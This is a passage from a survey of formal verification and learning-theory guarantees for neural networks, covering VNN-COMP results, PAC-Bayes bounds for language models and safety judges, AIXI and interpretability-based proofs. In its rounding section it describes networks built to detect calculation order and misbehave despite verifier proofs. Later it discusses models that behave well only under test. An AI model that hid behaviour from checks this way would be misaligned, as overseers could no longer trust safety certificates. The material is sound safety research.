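But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard by translating logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(B − A − C) returns 0 when this clause is true and 1 when it is false. The network adds up the outputs of one such unit per clause, and further units check that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The property "the sum is never 0" then holds exactly when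 the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and so the delivery driver's problem too.

Particular networks can be far easier to verify than the worst case. The main competition for these tools includes 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 100.

### From ACAS Xu to the verification competition

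*Reluplex* introduced a solver that gained its speed by delaying splitting. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), which used it to look for stable regions around images, the solver handles the linear part of the problem first and turns to the ReLU units only as needed. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that a unit's input and output may not match until the solver repairs them. If repairs fail, the solver splits on that unit. This method made it possible to verify networks about ten times as large as before.

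Their test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five advisories. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes one of the ten properties. If the two aircraft are at the same height, the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and they are more than 12,000 feet apart, the network must keep advising "clear of conflict".

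In the original work a single check took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that by 2025 three tools could each answer all 186 questions about these networks, taking less than two minutes per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

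VNN-COMP has compared such tools every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by supplying either a proof or a valid counterexample. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. These are some of the results of alpha-beta-CROWN, which won in 2025:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Time limit per question | Solved |
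|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | a sentence keeps its class when people reword it | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | advisories fit the positions of the aircraft | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | small pixel changes don't alter the label | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | same | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | same | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
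| VGG16 | 138 million | same | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

In the competition's regular track, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or 95 per cent, but two fifths of the questions came from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. The rates for the image networks are hard to interpret. The researchers who proposed the CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer questions removed the images that a basic method could already handle, so alpha-beta-CROWN would do better on randomly chosen images. But they had also trained the networks in ways that make them more stable or easier to verify. The two vision transformers label only 60 and 62 per cent of their test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent on the same set of small photographs.

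The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the tool solved every question about it. Some of those questions let only a single pixel vary, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also multiply computed quantities together, and straight lines bound products less tightly than a ReLU.

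*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the regular track. VGG16 was still the largest network. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

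An AI-written verifier is a greater risk than an AI-written proof in Lean, because the competition does not require tools to supply a proof that another program can check. The organisers hope to require this eventually, but for now users have to trust the whole tool. In 2025, one test set contained 50 false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find. Two tools reported proofs, one for 12 of the properties and the other for 18.

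Verifiers keep getting faster. Davis and colleagues (2026) obtained consistent gains by having the verifier try several possible splits before choosing one. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents a way to discard cases early, which Kaulen and colleagues credit with more than halving the running time on one control problem. Others spread the work over many graphics processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). In the worst case, though, doubling a verifier's speed lets it handle only one more undecided unit in the same time.

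Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. For networks of that size, nobody has proved even the kind of stability that the competition tests.

### Language models

The smallest networks in the table are the ones most closely connected to language. In safeNLP, a language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which researchers then reduce to 30. A separate network with one hidden layer of 128 units sorts these shorter lists into two classes. One version recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and another recognises medical questions. The proofs cover only this small classifier, not Sentence-BERT.

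The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, convert every version into numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and refuted it for 647. However, a new rewording can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

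Researchers have also proved properties of small transformers that classify text. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues proved that, for some short reviews, small changes to the numbers representing a word would not change whether the network classified the review as positive. These networks choose between two labels, whereas a chatbot generates text.

For a chatbot, X would be a set of possible conversations. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try every text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can read about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. A proof has to describe X by a rule, such as a grammar, and reason about the whole set at once.

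For images, small numerical changes provide such a rule, because they hardly affect what a person sees. Language has no close equivalent. "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" differ by one word, but a good medical assistant must respond very differently to them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also warns against forcing a model's output to change only slowly with its input. Such a limit would make stability easier to prove, but it would prevent the model from focusing sharply on particular words, as many tasks require.

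### What the proofs leave out

Stability is a weak property even for images, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable. A stability proof is useful when the original photograph is labelled correctly, but it covers only images very close to that photograph, and the camera's next picture is not one of them. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the task is to check whether the label of the object in view stays the same when a robot's camera moves by up to about a hundredth of a millimetre.

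To prove that a chatbot tells the truth, someone would have to define Y, the set of acceptable answers, for every question in X. That requires a formal account of which statements are true and which answers mislead without being false. Harmlessness is even harder to define, because harm depends on what the user does with the answer. A faster verifier would not help with either property, because nobody has defined the sets it would need.

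Verification requires a formal definition of correctness, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that if we could write one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore." That is true of recognising pedestrians, but ACAS Xu is an exception. Its designers had already computed the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, and they trained the networks to reproduce it in far less memory. People can also specify just part of what they want. The lecture notes give the example of a network that assesses credit applications and must ignore certain personal characteristics.

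The most meaningful properties in the competition concern controllers, the programs that steer a machine. In the benchmark *cersyve*, a tool has to prove or disprove that a controller keeps a machine that starts in a safe region inside that region. This is an invariant like the one for the cash machine, and it covers the whole range of states under study, not just the neighbourhoods of a few examples. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12 questions, six with a proof and six with a counterexample. But the machines are simple enough that two to six numbers fully describe the state of each. The tool also verifies the controller together with equations for the machine's motion, so a proof may not hold for the real machine if those equations are wrong.

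### Rounding

The worked example used exact numbers, but computers round. A common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 exactly but not 16,777,217. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Exact arithmetic gives 1 in either order.

Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and sometimes timing. Because of rounding, the order can change the result. *TAO* (2025) notes that a network can therefore violate a property when it runs, even if a valid proof shows that the property holds in exact arithmetic.

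Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and behave differently depending on the result. A sum like the one above could serve as the detector. It equals 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier would rule out harmful behaviour triggered by a 0. Their attacks misled every verifier they tested. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they still bound the network's exact output. Szász and colleagues argue that bounds on the rounded output are much harder to compute.

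In a network not designed to deceive, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when the output is close to the edge of Y. Engineers can then prove a stronger property with some margin, provided they know how large the errors can get. Such close cases occurred at VNN-COMP 2025, where some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. NNV, a tool that can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees on larger networks, initially came first on CIFAR-100, with 190 reported proofs. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance earns full points but doesn't refute another tool's proof, so two tools can both earn points for opposite answers to the same question.

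This is Fetzer's objection of 1988 in a measurable form. A network from an untrusted supplier needs a proof about the rounded calculations themselves.

### Can formal methods still be the foundation?

In *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, a poster at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Chawla argue that people distrust AI because models misbehave and nobody has a principled understanding of when or why. They think formal methods justify more trust than benchmarks or searches for bugs do. In their view, researchers could use formal methods to prove that a trained model is safe, steer training towards models that satisfy safety properties, and explain what goes on inside a model.

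The stability proofs cover more images than anyone could ever test, and the attempts to find them also exposed hundreds of violations. Some of the competition's image networks became verifiable partly because researchers had trained them with verification in mind, which supports the idea of steering training. The vision transformers' results suggest how much such training can reduce accuracy, and a company that sells a frontier model is unlikely to accept a loss anywhere near that size in exchange for a proof of stability.

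In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of the software-testing library Hypothesis bases his objection on the steps on either side of the proof. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it and the reality in which the program runs, and considers every gap between them a substantial difficulty. For neural networks, the proofs at VNN-COMP narrow only the gap between specification and program, and the rounding attacks show that they don't fully close it. Beyond the competition, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* and found that scaling to large models and validation in real use also remained unsolved. Their search terms included language models, which they still list as a subject for future research.

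In the conference keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) argues that formal methods can scale to frontier models. He presents methods that certify how safely a model writes code or how likely a conversation is to turn catastrophic. His group's work on catastrophic conversations defines a probability distribution over conversations, samples from it and calculates bounds on how often the model gives a dangerous reply. Because the distribution is explicit, the result is more informative than a benchmark score, and it can apply to a model of any size. But a bound on frequency is a different kind of statement from a proof that dangerous replies never occur, and it no longer holds under distribution shift.

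Singh also proposes to enforce specifications while a model is running. For example, a program can block each token that would break the grammar of a programming language, so the finished code always has valid syntax. This works for the largest models because the proof is about the blocking program and doesn't depend on the model's weights. AI developers can use this method to reliably impose rules they can state formally, such as a ban on sending certain files. The network still determines whether the code does what the user wanted, or whether a chatbot's advice is true.

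## Guarantees about learning and mathematical definitions of intelligence

Nobody can write down the set of acceptable replies to "explain my diagnosis", but people can collect examples of good and bad ones. Learning theory studies what a set of examples can guarantee about other cases. Its theorems usually bound how often a trained system errs, without identifying which cases it gets wrong.

### Probably approximately correct learning

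The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave an exact definition of successful learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Suppose an unknown rule divides emails into spam and ordinary mail. A learner receives m emails with correct labels, drawn independently from a distribution D, and chooses a function h from a set of candidates H. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels another email from D. The learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if

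*for every D and every rule in H, the error of h is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.*

Here ε is the error the user tolerates, and δ is the risk that an unrepresentative sample misleads the learner. Valiant also required the learner to be efficient, which rules out trying every function in H one by one.

If H is finite and the learner always finds a function that fits all its examples, a short calculation shows how many examples are enough. Take one function whose error is greater than ε. It labels a random email correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it labels all m correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

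m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a single candidate, ln|H| is 0, and the formula describes ordinary testing. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives an error of about 3 in 10,000, the same as for the cash machine's withdrawals. The term ln|H| accounts for choosing the function after seeing the data, because with many candidates some will fit by luck.

A language model would need an enormous number of examples. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 112 billion bits, so H contains 2 to the power of 112 billion functions, and ln|H| is about 78 billion. For an error of 1 per cent, the formula requires about 7.8 trillion independent examples. The choice of δ hardly matters, since reducing it to one in a million adds fewer than 1,400 examples. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and tokens from the same document are not independent. A language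 model also cannot fit its data perfectly, because the same words often continue in several ways. The corresponding bound for learners that make some training errors replaces 1/ε with 1/(2ε²), which raises the requirement to about 390 trillion examples. Even with that much data, a developer would have a guarantee only for further data from D.

### Why compression helps

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that the size of H cannot explain why deep networks do well on new data. They gave 50,000 training photographs random labels, and standard networks still learned the labels perfectly. On new photographs these networks did no better than chance, which with ten classes means an error of 90 per cent. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training photographs, and they labelled most new ones correctly. A bound that depends only on H and m is the same in both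 experiments, so even after perfect training on the true labels it has to allow for an error of 90 per cent, which is not a useful guarantee.

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes vacuous bounds for language models mainly to the models' huge number of parameters. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) finds that measures based on the size of a network's weights usually fail too, and that some get worse as networks generalise better.

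Better bounds treat some functions as more plausible than others. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each function h a weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

error of h ≤ training error of h + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

A common choice is to give a function a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ if its compressed description takes k bits. The penalty then depends on the compressed size of the trained model rather than the number of models training could have produced. This separates Zhang's two cases, because a network that has memorised random labels needs a long description to store them all, while a network that has found a pattern may have a short one. PAC-Bayes theory, which includes most of the recent results, extends the idea to random choices among functions.

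*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first useful bounds for language models, some with more than 800 million parameters. Each document counted as one example, which kept m, the number of examples, small. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the models therefore had to be compressed so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text. Their own method counts every token as an example, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. They evaluated Llama 2 models, rounded to 2 bits per parameter, on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. They proved that the 7-billion-parameter model's top choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for a random guess.

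For the model with 70 billion parameters, the bound is 58.3 per cent. The larger model predicts text better, but at 2 bits per parameter the square root is about 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smaller one. The guarantee also does not cover new contexts, because it holds every context in the collection fixed and applies only to new draws of the next token.

Developers normally train larger models on more text. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) assume about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They find that the bounds then improve with size, because larger models' losses vary less from token to token and rounding their parameters does less damage. In a typical example, a model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in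 7 on its training text. The bound guarantees about 1 in 45 when the tokens are drawn again, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. But a model that predicts natural text well can still write bad text, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of what it writes may be more relevant to bound.

### Bounds on correct answers and on safety judges

By 2026 researchers could prove bounds on how often a model answers correctly. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks from mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. An automatic checker rewarded correct answers. Because the base model is fixed in advance, the compressed description only has to record how the new training changed it. They first trained a large set of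 adjustments, then trained a tiny set to imitate the result, and rounded each remaining number to one of five values. This made the adjustments almost 15,000 times as compressible and preserved 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy. The accuracy they could prove was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

These bounds hold only if the base model does not depend on the examples. Many of the examples came from public collections, so Qwen's original training data may have included some of them.

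Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply the same idea to safety judges, language models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe. They adapted existing judges to new data and compressed the adaptation. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest compressed adaptation takes 80 bits. If the judge with that adaptation fitted its data perfectly, the PAC formula with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 would require about 5,800 examples, compared with 7.8 trillion for the full 7-billion-parameter model. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the quality of the bound depended more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the size of the judge.

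This is much closer to what people want from a safety guarantee, but an error rate is an average. If replies that help someone build a weapon make up less than 1 per cent of the data, a judge with a 1 per cent error rate could approve all of them.

Most of these proofs concern a compressed model, which may behave differently from the original. Bazinet and colleagues bound the original's error too. They train a simpler model that has a good error bound and count how often the two models disagree on new, unlabelled examples. The original can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates, plus a margin for the limited sample. They tested the method on several networks, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

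A developer who only wants an error rate can get one more simply by testing the finished model on fresh labelled examples, which requires no compression. Lamb and colleagues object that labelled safety data are scarce and that a test does not explain why a model generalises. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a few thousand more labels. Their second objection is stronger, because the explanation these bounds offer might also help predict when generalisation will fail.

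### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. For the safety judges, this means the monitored model, its instructions, the way it selects tokens and the mix of prompts must stay the same. An update to the monitored model requires a new calculation.

A bound on error still holds in a weaker form if the distribution of inputs shifts by a limited amount. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as under the training distribution D, an error rate of ε under D can grow to at most kε. For example, if the error rate under D is 1 in 10,000 and some inputs become up to 1,000 times as common, the bound rises to 10 per cent. But if the system meets inputs in use that never occur under D, no such k exists and the bound no longer applies.

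Alignment depends on such inputs. If the signs that would let a model recognise real use never occur under D, a safe model and one that behaves well only in tests can have the same error on D. No theorem about that error can then distinguish them. Compression does not solve this either, because the safe model is not guaranteed to have the shorter description.

Aaronson argues that, from this perspective, alignment is a problem of generalising to a different distribution. PAC learning helped explain why learners succeed on new data from the same distribution. He wants theorems that explain why today's models often succeed on data from other distributions too, perhaps because the rules they learn are sparse (they depend on few features) or separate the classes by a wide margin. Any such theorem needs an assumption about how the new data relates to the old. For alignment, someone would also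 have to justify that assumption for a model that may be able to distinguish tests from real use.

Zhu and colleagues can also prove a bound for the new distribution if they have labelled examples from it, but this amounts to testing the model again after the change. That may be good enough for a model that writes database queries, but it is too late for a system whose first serious mistake is irreversible. The problem is harder for agents because their actions affect which inputs they receive next, and the theorem does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes between training and use. Even interactive proofs, in which a learner convinces a weaker checker that it has learned well, usually concern a fixed distribution.

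### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A theory from the 1960s does without a fixed distribution. Ray Solomonoff considered the problem of predicting a sequence of bits, which could be a record of everything a robot's sensors have registered. His method considers every program that a universal Turing machine can run and gives a program p of length ℓ(p) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)). It discards the programs whose output conflicts with the bits seen so far, and it predicts the next bit from the weight of the rest. In symbols, if x is the sequence so far,

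M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. After 01010101, the short program "repeat 01 forever" outweighs the longer programs that print these eight bits and then something different. The compression bounds for language models use the same kind of weights, with the output of a practical compressor in place of the shortest program.

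Suppose that some computable process μ generates the bits, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 K(μ). For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total is at most about 350, so the errors eventually become negligible. The bound holds even if the process changes its behaviour over time, provided that a program can describe the change. However, the bound does not limit when the errors occur. A process that follows one pattern for a million steps and then reverses it needs only a slightly longer program, and the predictor can be badly wrong when the reversal comes.

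In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, AIXI. At each step t the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. If it plans up to step m, it chooses

aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, would produce both the observations and rewards so far and the future ones under consideration. It serves as Solomonoff's prediction of how the world will respond. The alternating steps before it work backwards from step m, averaging over possible observations and rewards (Σ) and choosing the best action (max). AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all computable worlds that fit its experience, giving simpler worlds more weight.

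Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 based on the same idea. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, which is at most 1. A chess program scores poorly because it earns rewards in very few environments. AIXI, with matching weights, has the highest possible score.

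These definitions are exact, but no computer can evaluate them. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print x. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later, and because the halting problem is undecidable, there is no general way to tell whether it will. K is uncomputable for the same reason. Running more programs for longer gives better estimates of M(x) from below, but nobody can calculate how far off they are.

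The definitions also depend on the choice of universal machine, which determines which programs are short. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that on some machines, the shortest programs describe worlds in which any departure from a fixed routine ends all reward forever. AIXI will then stick to the routine, even a poor one, as long as it yields some reward, and will never discover that the danger was imaginary. A high score also isn't evidence of good behaviour, because the measure counts rewards regardless of what the agent receives them for.

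### Why powerful predictors are complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable theory of prediction is nearly as simple and general as Solomonoff's method, which nobody can run. In his setting, a predictor is a program that reads the first bits of an infinite sequence and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how long that takes.

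For every predictor p there is a sequence that p always gets wrong. A program can generate it by repeatedly running p and printing the opposite of p's prediction. That program consists of p plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits. It cannot learn this sequence, so the sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, and p must have a complexity of at least about n bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must therefore be highly complex, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

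Such predictors exist and need only be slightly longer than n bits. Legg describes one that runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and bases its predictions on a program that matches the data. But the predictor must contain the exact number of these programs that produce output forever, and no general method can compute that number.

When n is large enough, it is also impossible to prove that a given program p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose a program searches through the proofs of a logical system whose theorems are all true, and prints p when it finds a proof that some program p has this ability. The search program is short, because it contains only the rules of the system and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the search succeeded, the search program would be a short description of p. But p has no description much shorter than n bits,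 so for large n the search can never succeed. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of system and machine, proofs become impossible when n is in the order of 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence. He extends both results to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will earn rewards.

The theorem is less restrictive if the predictor is allowed to be slow. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, so the sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to compute. But that predictor would be too slow to use. If the predictor has to be fast, there is a sequence it fails to learn that is also quick to compute, so the argument applies again.

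A learner can also acquire complexity from data. The program that trains a language model may be short, but the trained model takes up billions of bytes. To contradict the trained model at every step, a sequence generator would have to contain the model, or the data and everything else needed to retrain it. The theorem therefore allows a simple training method to produce a powerful predictor. However, the full extent of that predictor's power cannot be proved, and Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem does not cover narrower claims, such as the claim that a predictor never prints three 1s in a row, although related incompleteness results directly concern safety certificates.

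### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has tried since 2018 to combine the strengths of both theories. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she aims to define an intelligent agent as generally as AIXI does, but for agents with limited computing power, and to prove results about how well such agents learn. The main quantity is regret, which is how much less reward a learner collects than it would have collected by following the best strategy with knowledge of the environment from the start. A learner succeeds if its average regret per step approaches zero.

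Most theorems about regret assume that the learner can recover from every mistake. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and the learner doesn't know which, it cannot find out safely, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret. In 2019 Kosoy proved a regret bound for learners that can sometimes let an advisor act for them. The advisor has to avoid irreversible mistakes and take the best action at least occasionally. The learner gradually works out which actions are safe and needs the advisor less and less. This is one of the few results that deal with irreversible mistakes, but it covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions, and the learner must start with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

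The real world is too complicated for any agent's list of hypotheses to include a full description of it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that it rains on 30 per cent of weekdays, with nothing specified about weekends. Each hypothesis is formally a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward under the worst distribution in the set. It would choose an action that earns 0.5 on average over one that earns between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, depending on the distribution.

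This gives limited protection against distribution shift. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy let an adversary choose a new distribution from the set at every step, even in response to the agent's past actions. They characterise the problems in which a learner's average regret, measured against the best worst-case reward, still shrinks at a reasonable rate. The guarantee holds through any change that stays within the set, so it is useful only if the set is large enough to include what will happen and small enough that the best worst-case reward is still worth having.

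Another of Kosoy's 2025 papers, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, considers learners that may give several possible answers at once. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes in N rounds stays bounded, grows like √N, or grows like N, depending on the set of hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy do not address whether a computer could run their learning methods efficiently. Their theorems also apply to algorithms that use an explicit set of hypotheses, whereas a language model's assumptions about the world, if it has any, are somewhere in its billions of parameters. To apply the theorems to a language model, someone would first have to find out what its parameters represent.

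## Using explanations of a network to prove or estimate what it does

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what a trained network's parameters represent and which steps it computes, and to write those steps down as an algorithm. Such an explanation could make a proof about what the network does much shorter. Someone who wants to prove that an eight-digit calculator adds correctly has to try all 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers if she can only press the keys and read the display. If she can open it and see that it adds one column at a time and carries, she has to check only 200 cases per column, which cover every pair of digits with and without a carry.

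### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried using explanations of 151 small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They had trained each transformer to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers answered 99.92 per cent correctly on average. There are only 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible lists, so every one can be checked, but the aim was to prove a bound with less work than checking them all.

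All 151 networks work in nearly the same way. An attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, gives each number in the list a weight and adds up the numbers' contributions in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the list 10, 53, 20, 50, the 53 gets about 98 per cent of the total weight. Each number's contribution mainly raises the score for that number, and the network returns the number with the highest score.

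Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. These are four of them, with averages over all the networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts of the network separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
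| The same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because the head computes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, it must also be right on a list that mixes their numbers. The third strategy avoids checking even these lists by finding the worst case for each part of the network and adding them up. But two parts may have their worst cases on different inputs, so the total may be worse than any single input could produce. Interval arithmetic was too loose for the two ReLU units for the same reason. The strategy corrects for this by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

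The shorter proofs needed more of the explanation and gave weaker bounds. The bounds also depended on the quality of the explanation. Some strategies replace a large table of numbers in the attention head with its single strongest pattern, and the accuracy that could be proved this way was higher for networks where that pattern was more dominant.

Such a replacement leaves an error that is small but has no structure that anyone can describe. The table is a product of several matrices, and its strongest pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table causes little error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

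For example, suppose a result contains 10,000 leftover errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless we can prove that the signs do not all agree. Real networks have many layers in which such errors can build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

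Later work has used compact proofs mostly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a test for explanations obtained by other methods, since inaccurate explanations lead to weak bounds and complicated ones lead to long proofs. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the test to small networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking all 14,400 inputs, a modest saving on such a small task, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Gross and colleagues suggested getting past the accumulating errors by replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens.

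### Estimates that a discovery can overturn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research group, funded the work on compact proofs and has described its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. By then it had already given up strict proof as the goal because, as Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) explain in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a proof has to rule out every correlation or coincidence that could change the result, including those nobody has thought of. An estimate only has to include the ones someone has noticed.

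The reasoning behind such an estimate is called a heuristic argument. Its main rule, the presumption of independence, is to estimate the probability of two events A and B both happening as P(A) × P(B) if nobody knows of a connection between them, and to revise the estimate if a connection turns up.

Prime numbers give a small example. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 25 are prime. For how many x in this range are x and x + 2 both prime? If the two events are independent, the answer should be about 100 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25. Three discoveries then revise it:

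- Every prime except 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number in general. The estimate doubles to 12.5.
- For a prime x above 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 about half the time, compared with a third of the time for odd numbers in general. This lowers the estimate by a quarter, to 9.4.
- Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about 8.3.

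The true number is 8. Nobody has proved that these corrections are the only ones that matter as the numbers grow, or even that there are infinitely many such pairs.

For x and x + 1 the first estimate is also about 6, but it turns out to be wrong once we notice that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Since 2 is the only even prime, the only pair of primes is 2 and 3. Applied to all whole numbers, the original argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that everyone has overlooked a reason.

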